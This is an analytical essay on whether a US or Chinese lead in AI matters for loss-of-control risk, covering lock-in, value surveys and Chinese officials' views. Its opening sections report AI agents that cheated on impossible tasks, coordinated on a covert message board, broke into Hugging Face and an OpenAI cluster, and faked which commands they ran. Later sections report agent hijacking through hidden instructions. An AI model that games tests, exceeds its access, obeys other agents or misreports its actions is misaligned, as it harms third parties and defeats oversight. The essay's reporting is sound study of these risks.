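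METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the test's designers estimate nobody could break into 30 to 40 percent of the programs in the required way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

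The agents were supposed to work alone, but one of them found a way to leave messages for the others in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took less than four hours to find a way to produce the right answer to any task.

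OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those answers. But the agents had read a public paper on the test that describes a further check on how an agent got its answer. They spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI had not included. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data, but none of this improved their scores.

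Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but carried on. One stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly infrastructure hacking" and wrote, "We should not." But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

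OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was and restarted the tests. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company then stopped the runs, locked the main model away, and later paused some of its training.

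OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them, so this was not a full loss of control. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone. But some drifted from their own tasks to collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. MIRI and others have long expected something like this, because an AI might seek access and resources, which help with almost any goal, even if no one trained it to want power.

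OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and argues that better safeguards would have made a large difference. It reports that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. It also says its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not examine the safeguards or check OpenAI's report.

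A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. If one agent in a thousand would start such an attack without safeguards, and one in 100,000 with them, a company running ten million agents would still have 100 that might start one. Agents that share a message board can all see what one of them discovers. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, but the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

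The incident is weaker evidence about superintelligence. It shows that training can produce agents that break rules to get a good score, cooperate without permission, and follow one another's instructions too readily, but not whether these tendencies will grow or shrink as models improve. OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping, which might fix much of the problem. But a more capable system might hide its behaviour better. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR studied, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Those were small, obvious tests, and the agents were usually trying to fool the scoring program, only rarely people.

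METR had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made mistakes, sometimes judged the agents too charitably, and had itself taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied but could not rule this out. If people need AI to find out what other AI has done, a misaligned model could be checking its own work, and this problem will get worse.

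Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### Comparing Chinese and American laboratories

In autumn 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. It asked them for help with things like phishing and malware, using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's models complied 95 to 100 percent of the time and the American models 5 to 12 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

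That huge difference concerns misuse rather than loss of control, because a model that helps a criminal write malware is doing what its user wants. Whether a model refuses harmful requests does not determine whether it will cheat, deceive its developers or resist correction. GPT-5.6 Sol passed OpenAI's checks for public release, yet copies of it joined the attack on Hugging Face.

CAISI's tests of agent hijacking are somewhat more relevant. CAISI defines hijacking as hiding instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will do something harmful. DeepSeek's R1 model tried to send users' login codes to the attacker in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for American models. Hijacking is a security weakness that a human attacker exploits, but the agent that resumed its attack after reading "GO" had also accepted an instruction from someone with no authority to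 give it. A model that strangers can easily hijack may also be easy for other AI agents to recruit, so this gap is some evidence that DeepSeek's agents would have behaved worse in the same situation.

The comparison is now old, and Chinese models differ from one another. CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and it would help with hacking. But it seemed better at resisting jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. If one Chinese company can make its models harder to hijack than another's, the weakness isn't a fixed feature of Chinese AI.

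CAISI is not a neutral judge either. Its duties include helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", according to NIST, the standards institute it belongs to. Its report on DeepSeek called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, and other researchers can repeat many of them because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. But CAISI ran its own copies of the models, so its results leave out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its online service. Safeguards outside the model can matter a lot, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

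Publishing a model's weights may affect the risk of loss of control more than anything CAISI measured. OpenAI could lock away the model that led the attack on Hugging Face because it had the only copies. A company that publishes a model and later discovers that it is dangerously misaligned can't recall the downloaded copies, and the people who have them can remove the safeguards. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the usual Chinese practice is riskier in this respect. But the added risk comes from how companies release their models, and American companies publish some open-weight models too.

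People who think American companies are safer also have to explain why the best-documented incidents happened at American companies. One reason is that the best American models are more capable. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the hacking and software engineering tasks than DeepSeek's best. A weaker model is less able to break out of a test environment, whatever its tendencies. The other reason is disclosure. OpenAI published a long account of its own failures and gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts, although it could remove confidential details from their report. A Chinese company could have had a similar incident without foreigners hearing of it. So the longer list of known American incidents is not evidence that American companies are more careless or that Chinese companies are safe.

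Disclosure can also lower the risk for developers behind the leader. A Chinese laboratory that reads OpenAI's report can close the same gaps before its own models are able to exploit them, whereas the leading company meets each new danger without that help. A follower that learns from such reports might therefore be safer than the leader was at the same level of capability, even if it spends less on safety. It would not get this benefit if it copied only the leader's methods for building better models.

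Chinese institutions have also written rules about loss of control. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that treats loss of control as a danger separate from misuse and sets "red lines" at which a developer should suspend work on a model. Outsiders can't easily tell how closely Chinese companies follow the framework. Written commitments are an unreliable guide to what developers do in either country. OpenAI had safety rules, working monitors and a team that noticed the early signs, but the monitors weren't running on the tests that went wrong.

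There is good evidence that some Chinese models have been easier to misuse and hijack than American ones, and it is reasonable to suspect that this reflects less work on safety in general. That falls far short of showing that a Chinese laboratory would be three times as likely to lose control of a superintelligence, as in the example at the start. People who rank loss of control first should still allow for some difference between countries. But those who justify a race on the grounds that American laboratories are more careful have yet to show that the difference is large.

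### Observations that would change minds

The most useful evidence on whether the risk depends on the country would come from giving equally capable Chinese and American models the same impossible tasks, with the same tools and safeguards, and counting how often they broke the rules. Open weights make the Chinese models fairly easy to test. If American models broke the rules far less often, people who think the country is irrelevant would have to reconsider, at least for systems of roughly today's ability. Similar rates would remove much of the reason supporters of racing have to expect an American winner to be more careful.

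How laboratories respond to incidents also matters. If a Chinese company found a swarm like OpenAI's within hours, stopped it and let outsiders study the transcripts, it would be difficult to argue that only American companies could manage the transition responsibly. Evidence that a Chinese company had hidden a serious incident and continued training would support that argument.

People who think the overall risk is small should be much more worried by an incident in which every normal safeguard was running, or in which agents kept going after their developers tried to shut them down. Agents that tried to deceive their developers, and not just a scoring program, would be another bad sign.

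People who think disaster is nearly certain should become more hopeful if rule-breaking kept falling with each generation of models, in tests that the models could not recognise as tests. They should become more hopeful still if researchers learned to read a model's goals from its weights and correctly predicted how it would behave in new situations. MIRI would object that a superintelligence might still differ from every earlier system in ways that no test had revealed. Anyone who finds that objection decisive will not accept even successful experiments on weaker models as proof of safety.

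## Whether the leading state's values would last, and how far the two futures differ

Even if the developers of superintelligence keep control of it, people who hold the leading-state view still have to show that the AI would carry the winning state's values, that those values would last, and that the rival's values would lead to a much worse future.

Invented numbers can show how much depends on each step. Suppose a Chinese lead has a 30 percent chance of becoming permanent control. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that the values that last depend on which state led, and in that case the Chinese future is worth 0.6 less than the American one. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, so *v*, the value of a rival's safe victory when one's own is worth 1 and loss of control is worth 0, would be 0.91. With 80 percent, 90 percent and 0.8 instead, *v* would be 0.42. This calculation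 leaves out any harm that a Chinese lead would do before control became permanent.

### How values could stop changing

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove most of the reasons why no government or moral code has lasted forever. Rulers have lost control because they died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes afterwards. New inventions, natural disasters and foreign armies also upset their plans. MacAskill says this history does not show that change will continue forever, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot.

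The best-known account of how this might work is *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which MacAskill summarises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In this account, a government that has no military rival and wants to keep a particular constitution forever would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. Then it would either let the AGI run the country or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. The robots would also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal ones.

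The government would store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single attack could destroy them all. The copies could be exact, whereas a tradition changes a little each time somebody passes it on. The working systems would learn and change, but the government could reload the original and have it check whether they had kept its values. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

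Such a regime might need less force than Aschenbrenner imagines. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. The citizens of a lasting dictatorship would then probably support it sincerely, because someone had designed them to. A democracy could also freeze its values by designing each generation to share the morals of the last.

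A regime would not need all this technology at the start. Forethought's essay describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40 more. Suppose the regime has a 5 percent chance of falling at each stage. If every stage lasts 10 years, it has about a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 stages, or 200 years. If each stage is twice as long as the one before, it has the same chance of surviving for more than ten million years. The argument therefore depends on whether each period of security really does make the next one longer. Without AI, few dynasties in history have got through more than five of these doublings.

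MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in how good the long-run future might be by about a third, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover. That would be a very large effect for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain. Karnofsky, who helped to popularise the idea of lock-in, listed it among the weakest parts of his argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* covers the mechanism much more thoroughly, but it explains what a government with loyal AGI could do, and a government might not want to do it.

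### Drift, succession and surviving rivals

An exact copy of a goal can still lead to disputes about how to apply it. A constitution written in 2030 would not mention most of what existed in 2330, and the reloaded AGI would have to judge a world it had never seen. Its answers might be consistent but differ from what its founders would have wanted. The mechanism also requires developers to give a system a precise goal that survives further learning, which MIRI doubts they can do. But if the enforcers' goals drifted, people would not necessarily become free again, because the machines that ran their country might be under nobody's control. This objection is therefore more useful to people who fear loss of control than to those who hope a tyranny would gradually soften.

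Succession is a harder problem for the would-be founder. Caplan argued that a regime needs each new leader to believe in it. An AI enforcer could uphold the regime even if they did not. But a ruler who keeps the power to amend the constitution passes that power on to his heirs, who may use it. To prevent this, he would have to give an AI final authority over himself as well, and few dictators would be comfortable with that. MacAskill suggests that the ruler might instead stay alive. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill accepts that even an immortal world dictator might change his mind or give up power, but considers this unlikely because the dictator would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with him.

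A government could lock in its values at home without conquering anybody, but its rule would last only if outsiders could not overthrow it. MacAskill thinks outsiders might be unable to do so if defence became permanently much easier than attack. Several blocs could then survive forever, each with its own values. This would help a Chinese dictatorship to last, but it would also protect the United States from that dictatorship, so coming second would do the United States much less harm. Coming first would still matter for anything that nobody owned yet, such as other star systems, which MacAskill suggests the first settlers might be able to keep.

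The leading-state view is stronger if attack is easier than defense, because the leader could then overpower everyone else before they caught up. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to leave one country or alliance far ahead, since even a small lead would grow. This again depends on the untested assumption that a lead would turn into domination.

Two countries could also lock in an agreement. Each would build its police and military AI to obey the treaty and let the other check that it had. To do this, they would need to read an AI's goals from its weights, which nobody can do yet. If they could, the treaty would solve a problem with Aschenbrenner's plan, which is that China has to rely on the promises of a country that has already won.

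### Whose values the AI would carry

Even a permanent American or Chinese lead might not preserve "American" or "Chinese" values. The values that last could be those of whoever was in office at the time, or of the company that trained the model. They could also come from the model's training text, without anyone having chosen them.

The Chinese government's 2023 rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and to embed socialist values. American companies have much more freedom in choosing their models' values. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have.

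The Chinese instructions seem to have had surprisingly little effect on models' general moral views. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Claude, and compared the results with answers from Chinese and American people. One questionnaire had 36 statements on topics such as loyalty, fairness and avoiding harm, with answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people. The other asked how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce, the death penalty and terrorism, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. The researchers gave each model both questionnaires 20 times in each language and averaged the results.

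All 20 models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second survey, Haslett and colleagues scored similarity on a scale from −1 to 1 and found that models made by American companies were closer to Americans by about 0.32, and models made by Chinese companies by about 0.29. On the first survey, the two groups of models did not reliably differ. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made the answers only slightly more like those of Chinese people.

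Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons, because companies keep their training data secret. One possible reason is that about half the text on the web is in English. Chinese companies may also have trained their models on the outputs of American models. Developers in both countries also train models to be harmless, which may bring the models' answers closer to those of American respondents, who rated statements about protecting others from harm much higher than Chinese respondents did.

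These results count against the idea that the builder's nationality determines an AI's character. But a model's views on divorce are weak evidence of whom it would obey, and the survey covered only models released by mid-2025. A government that wanted an army of loyal AIs would train them much more deliberately than Chinese companies have trained chatbots.

The state's influence shows in how Chinese models handle political requests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models with requests that were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place but were otherwise identical. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Whether a request would help people organise affected their responses more than whether it criticised the government, and their refusals extended even to peaceful rallies in the government's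 support. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media likewise often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together to act.

However, the models were cruder than the censors. They refused some harmless criticism, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising when asked. In Chinese, they changed the subject more often than they refused openly, and the strictest models weren't the hardest to get round. Liu and colleagues could not say whether Chinese regulation, training data or the companies' own choices caused the pattern. They also found it in open-weight models, so copies that people download abroad may behave the same way.

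A model can refuse to discuss a topic without being loyal to a party. A contributor to *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, reports that researchers who audited DeepSeek found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final answer. The model had apparently learned the facts and then learned to leave them out. So China's government has got companies to suppress topics, but there is little sign yet that it can instil its doctrine in their models.

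American models also have political tendencies. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often in Chinese than in other languages, and that Google's Gemini app refused more often than most models in every language because of its safety filters. Some refusals meant only that a model did not recognise the person. Haslett and colleagues also cite several studies in which models leaned towards liberal views, which no American law requires and many American voters do not share. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued high test scores in a way that OpenAI never intended. An American victory could therefore preserve values that neither the US government nor the public chose.

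### The government's disputes with Anthropic

The company that trains a model may not have the final say over how people use it. In April 2026 Anthropic itself decided which partners could use Claude Mythos Preview. Goldstein (2026) writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that two months later the Commerce Department, citing unspecified national security concerns, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The order kept both models off the market for weeks.

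The relationship involved cooperation as well as hostility. Earlier in June, news reports said that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, to work on offensive cyber operations. Goldstein presumes that the targets were China and Iran. He describes the company's relations with the national security establishment as "seemingly tortured".

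The government's order changed who could use the models but did not change Claude's constitution. If AI became militarily decisive, the power to decide who can use it would matter more than how a model answered moral questions. The order came from the executive branch, and foreigners who lost access had no vote on it. A contributor to the June LessWrong post expects the American government to take over the leading companies as they approach superintelligence, much as it would if private firms were about to build the first nuclear bomb. A company's constitution for its model might then have very little effect.

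The United States is still more open than China. Anthropic and the government argued in the press, so voters, judges and members of Congress could learn about the dispute and take sides. A Chinese company that defied the CCP in public would take a far greater risk. Openness does not guarantee that an American government would use AI well, but it makes abuse harder to hide, at least while journalists and courts can do their jobs.

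### Whether a secure ruler would loosen control

The CCP's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong and its national censorship system are the main reasons to expect a Chinese-led future to be worse. The party has done all this with human police, and it could presumably do more with AI systems that don't tire.

*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether this record would continue. It argues that a government needs to repress people only if it fears losing power. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow a CCP with superintelligence, its leaders could safely let people speak and protest. Tiny drones could stop anybody who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to monitor what everyone thought. Enormous wealth would also make it cheap to give everyone a comfortable life.

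The research on censorship gives some reason to expect less of it. If censors mainly want to stop people from organising, they have less to do once organising is no longer a threat. But the same research also gives a reason to expect more. Authoritarian governments tolerate some criticism today because they learn from it which officials are corrupt and which policies are failing. A ruler who could already learn this from AI would lose that reason to let people complain.

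The post itself mentions that dictatorships have rarely relaxed even when firmly in power, and that free speech may not be worth much if it can't change anything. China became much freer under Deng Xiaoping, but this followed the disasters of Mao's rule, not the kind of security the argument is about. The character of the dictator also matters. MacAskill and Davidson both think that anyone who becomes a world dictator is unusually likely to be cruel, and this danger would exist whatever the dictator's nationality.

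*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* argues that the persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs would hardly affect the value of a future with trillions of people, because nearly all of them would be culturally Han Chinese. One reason it gives is that the state may have brutally assimilated everyone else by then. This is one of the paper's weaker arguments, because it treats the success of the persecution as a reason not to worry about it and doesn't address how the regime would treat whichever groups it disliked next.

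He still expects average welfare under the CCP to be fairly high. But he prefers an American lead because he thinks the best futures require moral progress and that open societies with competing ideas are better at it. By his account, most of the movements to extend concern to women, minorities and animals began in the West. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about correcting mistakes, and both arguments favour the United States only as long as Americans can still debate and change their minds. MacAskill imagines AI enforcing liberal ideals descended from the American constitution for an extremely long time. People who admire those ideals might welcome this, but if later generations could not amend them, the United States would lose some of its advantage over China.

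### What the two publics want

Neither country's public is likely to decide alone how its government uses superintelligence, but what people want could affect what their leaders do. The evidence on this is thin. In the surveys that Haslett and colleagues used, Chinese respondents were less accepting than Americans of homosexuality, casual sex, abortion and divorce, and more accepting of physical punishment and of claiming benefits one isn't entitled to. They also put more emphasis on loyalty. But on the other questionnaire, the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so opinions evidently vary a great deal within each country.

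The survey of acceptable actions comes from the World Values Survey, which also asks about security and political systems. Those questions would be far more useful here, but some have no answers from China, so nobody can use the survey to say how much political freedom Chinese people would choose if they could.

A comment on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* describes a survey on whether people would create a system to make those who deserved it suffer unbearable pain forever. About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently said yes to such questions, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. The survey team excluded people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers, which left just over 1,000 of about 3,000 participants in several countries. Another commenter suspected that the remaining Chinese answers were still less careful than the American ones.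 Even if the answers are accurate, the gap between the two countries is small compared with the disturbing share who said yes in both.

Taiwan is better evidence that the difference lies in government rather than culture, because it shares much of the mainland's heritage and is a liberal democracy. This weakens the argument that a Chinese-led future would have to be illiberal forever, since a different Chinese government might hold different values. That possibility offers no reassurance if the CCP locks in its own rule.

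### The LessWrong debate

Most people who warn about China assume that a Chinese-led future would be worse and spend little time explaining why. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (April 2025) asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, to justify the assumption. He is a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. The post drew 87 comments, and readers upvoted good answers on both sides.

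In the most popular reply, Erich Grunewald argued that censorship in China would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions, while the United States has voters, courts, a free press and independent organisations that could restrain someone who tried to seize power with early AGI. He added that hardly anyone faces a choice between American AGI and Chinese AGI, and that a more realistic choice is whether China gets it 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. A policy that changes when China gets AGI by half a year may not decide whose values last.

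Jackson Wagner argued that Americans, who can replace their government every four years, might get a couple of chances to change course before anything became permanent, whereas China might get none. He was answering a commenter who expected the CCP to share the wealth from AI more equally. Wagner thought Xi Jinping did care about equality and common dignity, but pointed out that Xi opposes "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give consumers money even in recessions. Wagner also saw far less concern in China about superintelligence. In reply, Mitchell Porter quoted a 2024 report in which Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI.

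The best answer on the other side came from a user called sanyer, who doubted that anyone could align AGI with democracy. Like Katzke and Futerman, sanyer argued that whichever group controlled a superintelligence could override its own country's checks and balances. A commenter on the June 2026 sequel similarly argued that presidents, like party leaders, reach the top partly because they want power, so we should not expect them to leave a superintelligence unused.

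Porter went further, arguing that a superintelligence would be so powerful that the differences between human political systems would hardly matter, and that the culture and psychology of the people who built it might matter more. This seems too strong if the builders keep control, because their political system affects who gives them orders and who can stop them. The argument is more persuasive as a reason to doubt that either the American constitution or Communist doctrine would determine how a superintelligence behaves.

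In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* a user called JenniferRM defended the United States by appealing to its people and its ideals, which she said an American AI would learn from what Americans have written. Another commenter fairly objected that she was comparing the American people with Chinese leaders. Haslett's results also weaken her argument, since Chinese models have learned from much of the same writing. That commenter still favored the United States slightly, mainly because Trump would leave office within four years.

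*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues in China's favour that a party obsessed with staying in power would see an AI that escaped control as a rival. The post's writer thinks the party plans to put officials inside companies to watch for such an AI, though he admits that they might be afraid to report bad news, as happened at Chernobyl. If he is right, China would be better at avoiding loss of control, but this would not make its rule any better once it had an AI that obeyed.

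On balance, the answers support a modest preference for an American lead over a Chinese one. Grunewald and Wagner base their argument on institutions that exist now, and their critics cite nothing comparable in China's favour. But sanyer's objection concerns what superintelligence would do to those institutions, and nobody in the debate answered it well. The preference is therefore much better supported for the next few years than for the very long run, where the leading-state view puts most of the value.

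### Findings that would change the weight given to nationality

Nationality should count for more if researchers find a way to give a model a goal that survives long periods of further training, since this would make the mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in* more realistic. A simple experiment would be to train a model on one party's doctrine, let others try to train it out, and see what was left. It would also be useful to repeat Haslett and colleagues' surveys on the latest models. If Chinese models' answers had moved closer to those of Chinese respondents as their makers came to rely less on English text and American models, the country of origin would be affecting models more than it did in 2025.

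Nationality should count for less if the CCP relaxed censorship where its surveillance had become most effective. Xinjiang is discouraging so far, because heavy surveillance there came with mass detention. But officials there thought they faced a serious threat, so Xinjiang doesn't show what a fully secure government would do. Nationality should also count for less if American officials began to dictate the political views of models, or used orders like the one in June to punish companies that criticised them.

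The best evidence about the United States would come from an election. If a president with very capable AI lost and handed it over on schedule, it would be reasonable to trust American institutions more. If he used it to stay in office, the main argument for preferring an American lead would no longer hold.

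## How Chinese leaders and scholars rank the dangers

Americans who see loss of control as the greatest danger need Chinese leaders to fear it too, because a joint slowdown requires both governments to take part. Chinese officials and scholars talked about this danger more often in 2026. But some of the most powerful of them worry more about people using AI against the Communist Party, or about the United States using its advantage to hold China back.

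### Official statements about losing control

Xi Jinping named technological loss of control as a risk in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, according to Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution. Chan says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* that the risk has since appeared more often in official speeches and documents. In the same speech, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). That is Beijing's usual complaint about American technology controls, so Xi mentioned both dangers without saying which should take priority.

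A week later the website of Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, published Zhong Yan's commentary on the attack on Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong compares the AI agents to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. He explains Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips, which shows how a machine could do enormous harm without malice. The commentary quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control completely, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. Zhong concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real.

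So far this is close to what MIRI argues, but Zhong blames American policy. Zhong writes that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, and that the attack is an example of what can follow. Zhong asks governments to adopt laws, monitoring and emergency plans while they continue to develop AI, and to oppose any country that puts its own security above that of others, but does not propose stopping or slowing down. Amodei assumes that American companies would be more careful than Chinese ones and Zhong assumes roughly the opposite, both without good evidence.

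In October, Xinhua published a more technical article, *AI越界警示* (2026), by Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Hu writes that the recent incidents show that safeguards have fallen behind what models can do, but do not prove that AI is generally out of control or conscious. In its own tests, the institute found that some advanced models would, under certain conditions, exceed their instructions and attack real systems.

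Hu argues that a model that shouldn't go online should be disconnected from the network, not just told to stay offline, and that a person should approve any action that involves money, important data or factory equipment. Hu wants independent tests before highly autonomous models are released, and new tests whenever a model gets more tools or permissions. Hu also admits that China's methods for testing models during development and monitoring them after release need more work. The article doesn't mention slowing down, and Hu sees good safety testing partly as a way for China to gain influence over international rules.

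Among the scholars, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University comes closest to the shared-danger view. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he separates competition over chips, computing power and models from risks the two countries share, including cyberattacks, biological threats and losing control of AI agents. He suggests that each government name the departments responsible, that the two agree which incidents to report to each other, and that their officials and technical experts meet regularly. The shared-danger view also requires that avoiding loss of control come before competition when the two conflict. Sun does not say this, and he treats loss of control as one shared risk among several.

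### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the most detailed official ranking on 13 September, a day after Amodei called for pacing. Bloomberg found no sign that the timing was deliberate, and Chen did not mention the American proposals. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, he listed six risks, in this order:

1. Hostile forces use fake videos, AI-written articles and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up division, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
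2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier, and so endangers critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies can collect more secrets, and careless Chinese users leak data through foreign AI products.
4. Countries that are ahead in AI restrict exports and monopolise technical standards in the name of national security.
5. AI disrupts government and society faster than the law can adapt.
6. AI changes how armies fight.

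None of the six risks is about an AI that escapes human control. The fifth comes closest, because Chen mentions algorithms that nobody can explain and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for an automated decision. In extracts on the Chinese financial website JRJ, he also discusses popular open-source AI agents, but there he worries that outsiders could take over the agents' access to a user's computer. Chen gives American examples of the second risk, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

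Chen worries first about people who use obedient AI against the party. The Los Angeles Times described his article as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten party control, which might encourage people who hope for a joint slowdown, but the description is misleading if it suggests that he fears AI acting on its own. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) makes the difference clearer by contrasting his article with American warnings that AI could escape control or threaten humanity.

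Chen's remedies fit his ranking. He wants firm party leadership over AI, a national platform to monitor its risks, and better early warning. He also wants more research on chips and basic software, and more computing infrastructure. Anthropic likewise argues that AI's dangers are a reason for its own country to stay ahead.

The list does not necessarily represent the whole government's view. The Ministry of State Security catches spies and protects the party's hold on power, so its minister would probably put hostile foreigners first regardless of what his colleagues thought. Hu, whose job is testing AI, put misbehaving models first. These differences reflect Chinese institutions at least as much as China's national priorities.

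### The United States as the danger

Chen's fourth risk is the one Chinese officials raise most readily when Americans talk about safety. In September, after an American researcher's warning about extinction set off a public debate, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", the Los Angeles Times reports. The ministry said the American approach would disrupt global work on governing AI.

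The state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher about Amodei's proposal to pace AI development. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the newspaper called the proposal an attempt to curb China's progress through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from the global governance of AI.

Some Chinese scholars make this case more carefully. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that the warnings in Amodei's June essay on policy would help Anthropic reassure investors before it sells shares to the public. They say compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little, because it already does much of this work, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also argue that a coalition of democracies with tight export controls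 would bring the company closer to a government it had quarrelled with.

Yao and Guo also point out that Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. If he were concerned with the safety of humanity, they say, the ban would apply everywhere. This is their best point, because it shows how a proposal that looks like restraint to Americans can look like a threat to people in other countries. Amodei could answer that an army facing autonomous weapons may need its own, but a Chinese general could say the same. Their point about Anthropic's commercial interest in testing is weaker. They accept that a company's safety claims and commercial interests can support each other, so this interest does not show that the tests are unnecessary.

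Chinese state television gives a similar account. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), broadcast in early October, covered a report that an American military AI system had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, the Pentagon's plan for an "AI-first" force, and OpenAI's agents breaking into an Australian government health portal. It also showed Hinton saying that no country wants AI to take over. Viewers would gather that loss of control is a real danger and that it comes from America.

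Cowhig (2026) explains that China's "AI Plus" strategy aims to spread AI through the economy, government, research and daily life. According to the Los Angeles Times, this public emphasis on using AI rather than building the most advanced models lets Chinese diplomats argue that the United States is responsible for the most dangerous advances.

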